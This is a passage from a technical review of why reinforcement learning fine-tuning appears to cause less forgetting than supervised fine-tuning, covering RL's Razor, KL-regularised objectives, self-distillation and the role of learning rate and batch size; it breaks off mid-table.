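They first trained a small three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. In this stage, they labelled each digit with a random choice from its five correct labels. They then fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much of its ability to classify clothing it lost.

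One version of SFT trained on labels of 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. GRPO could converge on any labels of the right parity, and it retained more prior knowledge than either version of SFT, as it had with the language model. A third version of SFT, trained on "oracle" labels drawn from the solution closest to the starting network, retained more than GRPO and gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and retaining prior knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues ran about 500 configurations and checkpoints per method, with learning rates from 3e-6 to 1e-3, so a single badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the ranking.

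The oracle experiment is the paper's strongest evidence that on-policy sampling is only one way to preserve knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues fixed the distribution of oracle labels before fine-tuning began and trained with the ordinary SFT loss. They also showed more than that models with a small KL divergence tend to forget less, because they varied how far the labels moved the model from its starting point and found that forgetting changed too.

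Distillation gave a similar result. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning on ParityMNIST and used its outputs as SFT data for another. The second network matched, within noise, its teacher's performance on the digits and the clothing. It had never trained on its own samples, so the behaviour it learned seems to have mattered more than the algorithm that originally produced it.

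The oracle result has a confound, though. During its first stage the network had learned to spread its predictions over all five correct digits. Labels drawn from its own filtered predictions would therefore closely resemble those it had already trained on, and fine-tuning on them would be much like continuing the first stage without the clothing images. Labelling every even digit 0 changes the task much more. If the network had learned the random labels perfectly, always answering 0 would increase KL(π‖π0) by log 5 ≈ 1.6 over the oracle, and choosing between 0 and 4 would increase it by 0.9. The labels thus differ in KL, randomness and resemblance to earlier training. An experiment with equally random labels at different distances from the starting network would separate these effects.

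Carrying the result over to language models raises a harder problem. By Lemma 5.1, sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers gives the oracle distribution. Self-SFT uses the same procedure, yet it caused heavy forgetting on MMLU and Countdown in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, even though the procedure beat reinforcement learning in ParityMNIST.

Sample size may explain part of the conflict. ParityMNIST has ten labels, so a network can learn the whole filtered distribution from a modest number of images. A language model has vastly more possible answers, and Self-SFT trained it on at most five per prompt. If the model fits those five very closely, it becomes unlikely to produce other correct answers and ends far from the filtered distribution, even though every example came from that distribution. Fresh samples would correct this by supplying different answers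 each time. If so, both groups could be right about their own experiments, and Self-SFT's problems would come more from overfitting to a few answers than from using old samples.

### From filtering to policy gradient

The oracle shows what a nearby solution is worth but not why reinforcement learning should find one. Theorem 5.2 in *RL's Razor* is meant to supply that step. It concerns rewards of 1 or 0 and training without any KL penalty. Under certain conditions, it states, policy gradient converges to

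π† = argmin KL(π‖π0), over all policies π that the model can represent and that are always correct.

The proof splits training into two-part rounds. The first part filters the current model's answers for correctness, which by Lemma 5.1 gives the perfect policy closest to the current model. The second part moves the model to whichever policy it can represent that best fits the filtered answers, as measured by forward KL. This is SFT on the filtered answers, run to its optimum. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a policy gradient step follows the gradient of the same SFT loss, then apply existing convergence results for the alternating procedure.

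If the model can represent any distribution over the four answers, the procedure finishes in one round. Filtering gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the model fits these exactly, and later rounds change nothing. In this simplest case, then, the theorem describes SFT on unlimited correct answers from the starting model, with no need to sample again from the updated one.

Real policy gradient takes a small step towards the filtered answers and then samples from a slightly different model. Whether it still ends at the same place depends on the conditions of the theorem, and several of these are demanding:

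- Each round must fit the filtered answers exactly, or with errors whose total over all of training is finite.
- The main text asks for a convex family of policies, meaning that a mixture of any two policies in the family also belongs to it, and gives exponential families as an example. Exponential families are not convex in this sense in general. The appendix asks for an exponential family directly.
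- The appendix also asks that every policy in the family give every answer some probability, and that at least one policy in it be always correct. These two requirements clash if any wrong answer exists, because an always-correct policy must give wrong answers no probability at all.

Treating the perfect policy as a limit that training approaches would probably resolve the clash. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, and they offer the theorem to explain a tendency in real training. The requirement for exact fitting is a more serious problem, because it isn't met even for the four answers.

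### What small gradient steps do to A and B

The figures in this part are a new calculation and do not come from *RL's Razor*. Give each answer a score θ and make its probability proportional to exp(θ), the softmax rule that language models use for tokens. For a single prompt, the gradient formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) says that policy gradient changes each score in proportion to

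π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

At the start the average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. A's score rises by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 times the step size, and B's by 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 times the step size. A gains more, though both are equally correct, because the model samples it three times as often. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows, and the next step favours A even more.

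Natural gradient removes this effect. It is a version of policy gradient that measures step size by the change in the model's output distribution rather than in its parameters. The same 2019 paper proves that, with softmax scores, each natural gradient step multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of (step size × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A and B have the same advantage, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1 throughout.

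The table follows both methods with very small steps and exact averages, so that sampling noise plays no part.

| Accuracy | Plain gradient: A to B | Plain gradient: KL(π‖π0) | Natural gradient: A to B | Natural gradient: KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 7.5 to 1 | 0.38 | 3 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.84 | 3 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 58 to 1 | 1.07 | 3 to 1 | 0.86 |
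| 100% (limit) | all A | 1.20 | 3 to 1 | 0.92 |

The limit follows because plain gradient training leaves exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) unchanged. With the scores set to the logarithms of the starting probabilities, this difference equals 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. For accuracy to approach 100%, A's score has to grow without bound, while exp(θ_B) stays below 1/6.67 = 0.15, so B's share of the probability must shrink to zero.

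Plain policy gradient therefore ends at 1.20, above the minimum of 0.92. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the errors left in each round to have a finite sum. Near the end of training, each error is roughly the probability of a wrong answer. Under plain gradient steps, this probability falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so the sum is infinite. Under natural gradient it falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and training reaches the theorem's solution.

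The calculation is consistent with the looser version of RL's Razor. Policy gradient went to the correct answer the model already favoured, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below the 2.30 that would result from imitating a teacher that answers only B. The divergence was also fairly close to the minimum at the levels of accuracy that training usually reaches. But policy gradient can end up much further from the minimum when many answers are correct. If the starting model's 40% were spread evenly over a thousand correct wordings, collapsing onto one of them would give a divergence of log(1000/0.4) ≈ 7.8, compared with 0.92 for keeping them all.

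Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the same drift occurs in GRPO without a KL penalty. They show that the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities changes, in expectation, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. They confirmed this with a softmax policy that had three correct outputs, where training eventually put nearly all the probability on the one that was most likely at the start. Even when the outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling put one ahead, and later updates widened the gap. An answer that becomes rare enough also drops out of the samples. With 64 answers per prompt, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' GRPO runs, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 6% of the groups.

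A KL penalty changes the objective's optimum, but training does not necessarily reach it. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact optimum of the penalised objective raises the probability of every correct answer in proportion to its starting value, which leaves A and B at 3 to 1. It also shows that with a limited sample, more probable answers are more likely to be found and reinforced. Eight draws from the starting model, for example, would miss B 43% of the time and A 6% of the time. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) ran GRPO on a problem with 50 options, using a penalty that made the theoretical optimum a distribution with three peaks, but training put the probability on a single option.

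Rewards that give partial credit can make the problem worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which REINFORCE starts from a model that gives the best answers a probability of at least one in six. Average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answers first falls to an exponentially small value and takes exponentially many steps to recover. This happens with exact gradients and softmax scores, and a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it. The drop cannot happen when rewards are only 1 or 0, as the theorem assumes, because average reward then equals the probability of a correct answer. But many real rewards give partial credit, and for those the theorem does not guarantee that training stays on a short path.

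Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise distance from a reference policy that is repeatedly reset to the most recent one. If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, much as natural gradient does. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities.

These calculations treat each answer as a separate item with its own score. In a real network, a training step that makes one correct solution more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too, which could slow the narrowing or speed it up. Lochab and colleagues find signs of this narrowing in practice. When they modified GRPO to penalise uneven probabilities among correct answers, the chance of solving a problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition within 64 attempts rose by up to ten percentage points.

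### The theorem and the forgetting law use opposite directions of KL

Theorem 5.2 is about KL(π‖π0). The "forgetting law" uses KL(π0‖π), which predicted forgetting on ParityMNIST slightly better than KL(π‖π0) did. The proof that training stays close to the starting model and the evidence that closeness protects old abilities therefore use different measures of closeness.

At any given accuracy, the same policy minimises both directions of KL. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits each direction into three parts, which measure the change in overall accuracy, changes among the correct answers and changes among the wrong answers. With accuracy held fixed, both directions are smallest when the last two parts are zero, which means keeping A to B at 3 to 1 and C to D at 2 to 1, as natural gradient does at every step.

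They disagree about the cost of accuracy itself. These are the smallest possible values for the four-answer example:

| Accuracy | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.91 | 3.47 |
| 100% | 0.92 | infinite |

KL(π0‖π) is infinite for a perfect policy π because the starting model gave 60% of its probability to answers that π never gives. The same problem affects the paper's oracle, which is defined as the labelling q that minimises KL(π0‖q) among labellings that are always correct. If the starting network gives any probability to digits of the wrong parity, the divergence is infinite for every such labelling, so none is closest. Taking the limit as accuracy approaches 100% gives the filtered distribution again, so the labels in the experiment can still be the right ones.

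The disagreement matters more for the law's predictions, because between 95% and 99.9% accuracy the theorem's distance hardly grows, while the law's distance triples even along the best possible path. If forgetting follows KL(π0‖π), the last few points of accuracy should cause a lot of forgetting under every method, including reinforcement learning. GRPO may avoid some of it, because it makes no update when every answer in a group is correct. With 64 answers per prompt, that happens about half the time at 99% accuracy and 94% of the time at 99.9%.

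## The case for the regularised objective

Without a KL penalty, the reward objective gives the same top score to every policy that is always correct, however far it is from the starting model. If training without the penalty preserves old behaviour, the optimisation path must be the reason.

Adding a KL penalty to the objective gives it a single optimal policy, which is a reweighted version of the starting model. On this view, the objective determines what a model will keep if training runs long enough, and the source of the data affects only how quickly and reliably the model reaches that policy. Hardly anyone now defends this position in its pure form, but the mathematics behind it is exact, and both sides of the dispute use it.

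### The target inside the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π0(y)].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* back in leaves

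J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z.

Z depends on the starting model, the reward and β, but not on π. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*, and the best policy is π* itself. If the model cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy is the one with the lowest reverse KL to π* among those it can represent.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved this for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and most later papers cite them for it. Jaques and colleagues had already used the penalty in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues (2019), Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) made it standard in training on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy in passing but did not derive it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that researchers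 who treat control as statistical inference already knew the result.

The formula can be read as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the strength of the update, which is modest when the penalty is strong and amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth when the penalty is very weak.

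In the four-answer example, the starting model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and only A and B are correct. At β = 0.5 the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the weights of A and B to 2.22 and 0.74, while C and D stay at 0.40 and 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.56, gives the second row of the table.

| β | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | KL(π*‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
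| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 64% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 99% | 0.86 |
| limit as β falls to 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.92 |

In every row, A stays three times as likely as B, and C stays twice as likely as D until both have zero probability. The reward moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones and changes nothing else about the starting model. Each row is the policy closest to the starting model among those with the same accuracy, so the penalised optimum follows the path natural gradient takes.

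The penalty can outweigh a large gain in accuracy. At β = 0.5, the starting model scores 0.400 on J. A model that always answers A is right every time but scores 0.398, because the penalty for collapsing onto one answer is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy. The target scores 0.634.

### What happens when β reaches zero

As β falls, the target approaches the filtered starting model, which is the KL-minimal solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this distribution as the natural target for an absolute rule, such as that a chatbot must never swear.

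When β = 0, the objective can't be rewritten as a reverse KL to π*, because the exponent r/β is undefined and so is π*. J is then the expected reward. As β approaches 0, the optimal policies converge to a single policy, but at β = 0 many policies are optimal, including "always B". Explaining unpenalised reinforcement learning as reverse KL minimisation therefore requires either a limiting argument or a separate argument about the training process. Shenfeld and colleagues take the second approach with a convergence theorem, but ordinary policy gradient doesn't meet its conditions.

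Chen and colleagues use the identity, with β above zero, to describe reinforcement learning as mode-seeking. But in most of their runs, GRPO forgets about as little without the KL penalty as with it. The identity does not cover the runs without the penalty, so their low forgetting needs another explanation.

With a small positive β, the objective has the right optimum but scores it only slightly above a model that always gives the same correct answer. At β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues tested, the odds of a correct answer in the target rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the target is almost exactly the filtered model. (GRPO also rescales its rewards, which changes this factor but not the conclusion.) In the four-answer example, the filtered model scores 0.954 on J and "always A" scores 0.940. The difference is equivalent to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, which sampling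 noise could easily hide. This may be one reason why a model trained with a penalty can still narrow to a single correct answer.

### The early argument that KL minimisation does the work

Korbak, Perez and Buckley made the boldest claim for the regularised objective. They argued that reinforcement learning without KL minimisation makes a language model degenerate, while KL minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. They called this a double dissociation and concluded that KL minimisation seems to account for the success of combining the two.

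Korbak, Perez and Buckley give Generative Distributional Control as an example of KL minimisation without reinforcement learning. The developer defines a target distribution, such as the starting model restricted to texts that satisfy some condition, and trains the model towards it. They say the results are comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning. The method minimises forward KL, as SFT does, so its success suggests that having a target that contains the old behaviour matters more than the direction of the divergence. It is weaker evidence about whether on-policy data matters, because the algorithms that Korbak and colleagues describe for it sample from the model itself, or from an earlier copy, and then reweight the samples.

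Later results give less support to the claim that unpenalised training degenerates. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both ran GRPO without a penalty and saw little forgetting. The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. In Korbak and colleagues' example, a model rewarded for avoiding toxic language can end up producing a single nonsensical sequence, because that sequence is not toxic. Nonsense is less likely to be rewarded when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

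The two literatures also measure different kinds of forgetting. In the earlier work, forgetting included reduced fluency and diversity, measured by perplexity, entropy and repeated phrases. A mathematics model could lose much of the variety in its outputs and still keep its scores on other benchmarks.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set KL distance from its start. If so, the distance matters more than the penalty used to limit it.

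### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (March 2026) present the most developed theory for this position. In their two-curve model, SFT on new data alone drives w, the probability that the model puts on old behaviour, to zero. This holds for any two distinct distributions, even if they overlap.

Each update moves w, the old curve's share of the model's probability, towards the share of new-task samples that the model attributes to that curve. If w is 0.75 and the curves are six standard deviations apart, the share of samples is at most about 1%, so w falls. The same rule applies at every later step, and nothing in the loss stops the decline before w reaches zero.

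With reverse KL towards a mixture of old and new behaviour, the weight w settles at the intended value instead. The theorems also cover a subtler kind of forgetting, in which the old curve keeps its weight but moves. If the old curve is already in the right place, the pull on it weakens as the curves overlap less, scaling roughly as exp(−δ²/8) for curves δ standard deviations apart. This factor is 0.61 at two standard deviations and 0.01 at six. New behaviour is therefore more likely to distort old behaviour that it resembles.

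This comparison has the same confound as Chen and colleagues' simulations, because the target changes along with the direction of KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that their reverse-KL target retains the old behaviour. When old and new behaviour do not overlap at all, their formulas can supply the two missing combinations of target and KL direction. The table shows the part of the loss that depends on w, with a mixed target that is 75% old.

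| Weight on old behaviour, w | Forward KL, new only | Reverse KL, new only | Forward KL, 75% old | Reverse KL, 75% old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | infinite | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite | 1.70 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.39 |

Forward and reverse KL are both lowest at w = 0 when the target contains only new behaviour, and at w = 0.75 with the mixed target. How much old behaviour the best policy keeps therefore depends only on the target. If anything, forward KL penalises the loss of old behaviour more strictly once the target includes it, since losing all of it makes forward KL infinite but raises reverse KL to only 1.39.

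The replay theorem, in which SFT keeps old behaviour in proportion to its share of the data, fits this reading. The old examples have to be in the training data. Training on new data alone and then adding old behaviour to the model's output only keeps w above a minimum, and the trained part still collapses as before.

By the same logic, replay should protect only what it includes. When Lai and colleagues trained their vision-language model with SFT on all seven datasets at once, it averaged 62.9% on them, against 54.0% after training on them in sequence. Yet its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not in the mix, still fell by 14.3 points, nearly as much as the 16.9 points it lost in sequential training. Joint training did reduce the loss on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 12.0 points to 4.3.

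### Where the old behaviour in the target comes from

A harder objection is that the reward objective may not have the mixed target that the theorems assume. Suppose a model starts with 99% of its probability on old behaviour and only the new behaviour earns a reward of 1. Under the formula for π*, the old behaviour keeps a 75% share of the target only if β is about 0.29. At β = 0.05 its share is about two in ten million, so the target excludes the old behaviour almost as completely as SFT's does.

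This is usually what the developer wants on the new task, because the model's old answers there were wrong. The abilities worth keeping appear on other prompts, but the mixture model has no prompts. In the mixture model, old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, whereas a language model can answer a chemistry question in a new way and a history question in the old way.

The exact formula protects behaviour on other prompts only if training includes them. Where every answer earns the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) cancels and π* equals the starting model, whatever the value of β. Applying the penalty to a broad set of unrewarded prompts would therefore train the model to keep its old behaviour on them. Developers usually compute the penalty only on new-task prompts, and the formula then doesn't determine how the changes affect behaviour on other prompts.

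The theorems also assume that training continues forever, while fine-tuning stops after a few passes over the data. For curves that do not overlap, the equation for w can be solved directly. If w starts at 0.75, it takes about five units of training time to reach 0.25 and about 23 to reach 0.05. A short run with small steps can therefore keep much of the old behaviour, even when the model that minimises the loss has none of it.

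An anchored objective also needs data in which the old behaviour appears. If w, the share of old behaviour in the model's output, has fallen to 0.05, a batch of 32 samples from the model contains no old behaviour 19% of the time, and that update trains the model as if the target contained only new behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose mixing in some stored old samples, which are off-policy, and reweighting them so that the average gradient stays the same. With 10% stored samples, the chance of a batch with no old behaviour drops to 0.7%.

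### Anchors that are too weak or too recent

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan apply the same model to recent methods that sample from the language model being trained or a close relative of it. One of these methods, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. It gives high-reward answers exponentially more weight and adds a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. In this model, on-policy sampling alone does not protect old behaviour. Without the penalty, all the probability goes to whichever behaviour earns more reward, even though every sample comes from the current language model.

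Any positive penalty preserves some of the old behaviour if it doesn't overlap with the new. When the two overlap, the penalty coefficient has to exceed a threshold, because the penalty for losing the last of the old behaviour no longer rises steeply enough to counter the reward. This threshold is much higher when the behaviours are more similar. For a reference with 75% old behaviour and a reward advantage that makes each new answer count e times as much as an old one, the paper's formula gives a threshold of roughly 0.03 when the old and new curves are six standard deviations apart and nearly 0.2 when they are two apart.

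OAPL uses a frozen copy of the model, usually one that lags slightly behind the version in training, both to generate answers and to define the target. The target has the form of π*, with the frozen copy in place of π0. The target can reweight behaviours that the copy has but cannot restore one that the copy has lost. The theorem guarantees that OAPL keeps some old behaviour if the copy had any, though the amount may be very small. If the copy puts 75% of its probability on old behaviour, new behaviour gets one more unit of reward than old, and the temperature (which corresponds to β) is 0.5, the target puts 29% on old behaviour. At a temperature of 0.2, it puts 2% there.

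Updating the frozen copy compounds the loss of old behaviour. If OAPL reaches its target at a temperature of 0.5, then freezes a new copy and repeats, the old behaviour's share falls from 75% to 29%, then 5%, then 0.7%. The objective has to stay anchored to the original model to limit the total change, because an anchor to a recent copy only limits how fast the model changes.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) similarly depends on a copy of the model, which sees an expert's demonstration and supervises the model's own samples. In the theorem, the model converges to the behaviour that the demonstration induces in the copy, and it keeps as much of the old behaviour as the copy does. The proof assumes that the copy keeps at least some of it.

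### Implicit regularisation in the update

Lai and colleagues argue that the regularisation comes from the reinforcement learning update itself, not from the KL penalty. Removing the penalty barely changed their average accuracy, although it made training unstable. Their original paper, from July 2025, attributes the effect to the variance of the reward. The two papers that argue against them describe their claim differently. Chen and colleagues say they attribute the effect to a particular advantage estimator, while Shenfeld and colleagues say they attribute it to learning from negative examples.

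The argument starts from a measure of "forgetting risk". For an update g, the risk is gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the earlier tasks, which records how sensitive the model's answers on those tasks are to each direction of change in its weights. A large step in a direction that old answers depend on has a high risk. Lai and colleagues' theorem states that, for one update on one prompt,

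expected risk of the RL update = Var(r) × risk of the SFT update + an error term.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the variance of a 1-or-0 reward is p(1 − p). This is at most 0.25, falls to 0.09 when the model succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and is zero when it always fails or always succeeds. An RL update would therefore carry at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update, and often much less.

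So Chen and colleagues are right that the mechanism depends on the advantage, but Lai and colleagues do not tie it to one estimator, since they report low forgetting with three. Negative examples have no special role either, because the variance is the same for prompts the model usually solves and prompts it usually fails.

The proof starts from the RL update, which is the gradient of log π(y) multiplied by the advantage. The update's risk is therefore the squared advantage times the sensitivity of old tasks to that gradient. If these two factors are uncorrelated, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the average squared advantage is the variance of the reward. Finally, the proof replaces the average sensitivity for the model's own answers with the sensitivity for the reference answer, assuming the two are about equal.

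The theorem assumes that old abilities are equally sensitive to training on the model's own answers and on another model's, which removes the effect that Chen and colleagues consider decisive. If another model's answers disturb old abilities more, the difference in sensitivity goes into the error term. The theorem therefore can't show that variance matters more than the source of the data.

The variance-scaling explanation also does not fit GRPO, the algorithm at the centre of the paper. The theorem defines the advantage as the reward minus its mean, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance. On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.09 under the theorem's definition and 1 under GRPO, the same weight SFT gives every example. The only protection left is that GRPO skips prompts on which all answers earn the same reward.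 If variance scaling were the main cause, models trained with GRPO should have forgotten clearly more than those trained with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, but the average falls were 2.3 points for GRPO and 2.1 for RLOO.

A smaller weight on each update would have much the same effect as a lower learning rate. Risk grows with the square of the step, so halving the SFT learning rate would cut the risk of an update to a quarter, the same reduction that the theorem gives at a success rate of 50%. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for reinforcement learning. For gradients of equal size, that difference alone makes the risk of an SFT update a hundred times that of a reinforcement learning update.

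### What would count for or against the objective

The clearest test is to train on fixed data from another model. If the objective determines what a model keeps, adding a KL term towards the starting model, or replaying its old behaviour, should reduce forgetting for the same gain on the new task, even without fresh sampling. Switching between forward and reverse KL should matter much less, as long as the target stays the same.

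On-policy data should protect knowledge only temporarily if the objective has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. A model trained with unpenalised GRPO, which lacks such a term, might forget little in a short run and more in a long one. A student trained on its own samples to match a very different teacher should also forget, because the target is the teacher's behaviour rather than its own.

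Protection should also depend on which prompts the penalty covers. A penalty computed on general chat, where the target is the starting model itself, should preserve general abilities better than an equally strong penalty computed on the new task. If the choice of prompts made no difference, the formula for π* would explain little of what language models retain.

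## The case that learning rate and batch size explain the gap

The three positions so far offer different reasons why SFT on another model's answers causes a lot of forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Nirmit Joshi, Nathan Srebro and Eran Malach question whether it does. They found SFT settings that reached nearly the same gain on a new task but differed widely in how much the model forgot. They think earlier studies mostly measured the effect of harsh settings.

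The experiments varied only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). For a fixed number of epochs, a smaller batch means more updates, so a developer can lower the learning rate and still train the model about as much.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues mainly compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed for developers who have example answers but no reward. One model plays two roles. The student sees only the prompt x, while the teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration c, which is an expert's answer to it. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's prediction at the same point in the text. The published loss is

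L(π) = KL(π(·|x) ‖ teacher(·|x,c)).

This is reverse KL, but in practice Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL at each token because it worked better. SDFT is on-policy in either case because the student generates all the text.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each update,

new teacher = (1 − α)·old teacher + α·student,

with α between 0.01 and 0.05. A teacher that kept the starting weights gave stable training but worse results, and one that copied the student's latest weights made training unstable. SDPO, a related method, also uses a copy of the model with extra information as the teacher.

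The slow-moving teacher acts as an anchor because it retains part of the starting weights. In one of Joshi and colleagues' runs, α was 0.01 and training took about 126 updates, so the starting weights made up 0.99^126, or about 28%, of the final teacher. SDFT therefore belongs in the on-policy, anchored cell of the two-by-two table, and it differs from SFT in both the data and the target.

Shenfeld and colleagues claimed that SDFT learns more than SFT and forgets much less. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, then averaged its scores on six older benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 65.5.

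| New task | New-task score: start | SFT | SDFT | Older benchmarks: SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, SDFT kept each skill as the model learned the next, while SFT lost earlier skills. They attributed the retention to on-policy learning. They also tested whether the teacher alone could explain SDFT's success by training a student on fixed answers from the same teacher. This student did worse than SDFT on tool use, but the test measured performance on the new task, so it provides little evidence about forgetting.

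### Similar gains, different drops

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with the same model, data and older benchmarks. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SDFT | 1e-5 | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |
| SFT, harsh | 5e-5 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT, gentle | 1e-5 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |

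The gentle SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, and retained about 9.3 points more on the older benchmarks. A developer who chose settings by the tool-use score alone would pick the harsh one, and the model's instruction-following score would fall from 73 to 40, rather than to 70 with the gentle setting.

Gentler training settings also preserved earlier learning when the model learned one task after another. With a learning rate of 5e-5 in both stages, SFT on tool use erased much of the chemistry the model had just learned. When Joshi and colleagues changed only the tool-use stage, using a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, SFT preserved the chemistry and the general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

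They then revisited Chen and colleagues' experiments, using the released SFT answers for MMLU and IFEval and two of the Llama models. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
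| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU with Llama 8B, where SFT had originally forgotten the most, retuned SFT learned about as much as GRPO and forgot nothing on average. This is close to the strongest possible evidence against the on-policy position. The comparison of gains is only approximate because GRPO's gain had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs.

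The other three rows are less one-sided. On IFEval with Llama 8B, GRPO gained three points more than SFT, with about the same drop. With Llama 1B, SFT still caused a few points of forgetting and GRPO caused almost none, although SFT also gained more on IFEval. Tuning removed most of the gap in every row but closed it completely in only one.

The retuned runs took many small steps instead of a few large ones. For Llama 8B on MMLU, the learning rate fell to a fifth of its original value, but the smaller batch gave eight times as many updates. The product of learning rate and number of updates, a rough measure of how far training could move the weights, rose by 60%. On tool use it fell by 20%. The larger steps in the original runs, rather than the total amount of training, seem to have caused the forgetting.

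### SFT and SDFT under the same selection rule

Joshi and colleagues also ran a systematic search, because one good SFT run picked out after the fact would be weak evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam, with seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and three batch sizes. This gave 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, for which they also tried two values of α. They measured how well the model retained its earlier abilities in nine categories, including two safety tests.

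For each method, the table shows gain and drop at two settings, the one that maximises gain minus drop and the one that maximises gain alone.

| New task | Method | Chosen by gain minus drop | Chosen by gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | same setting |
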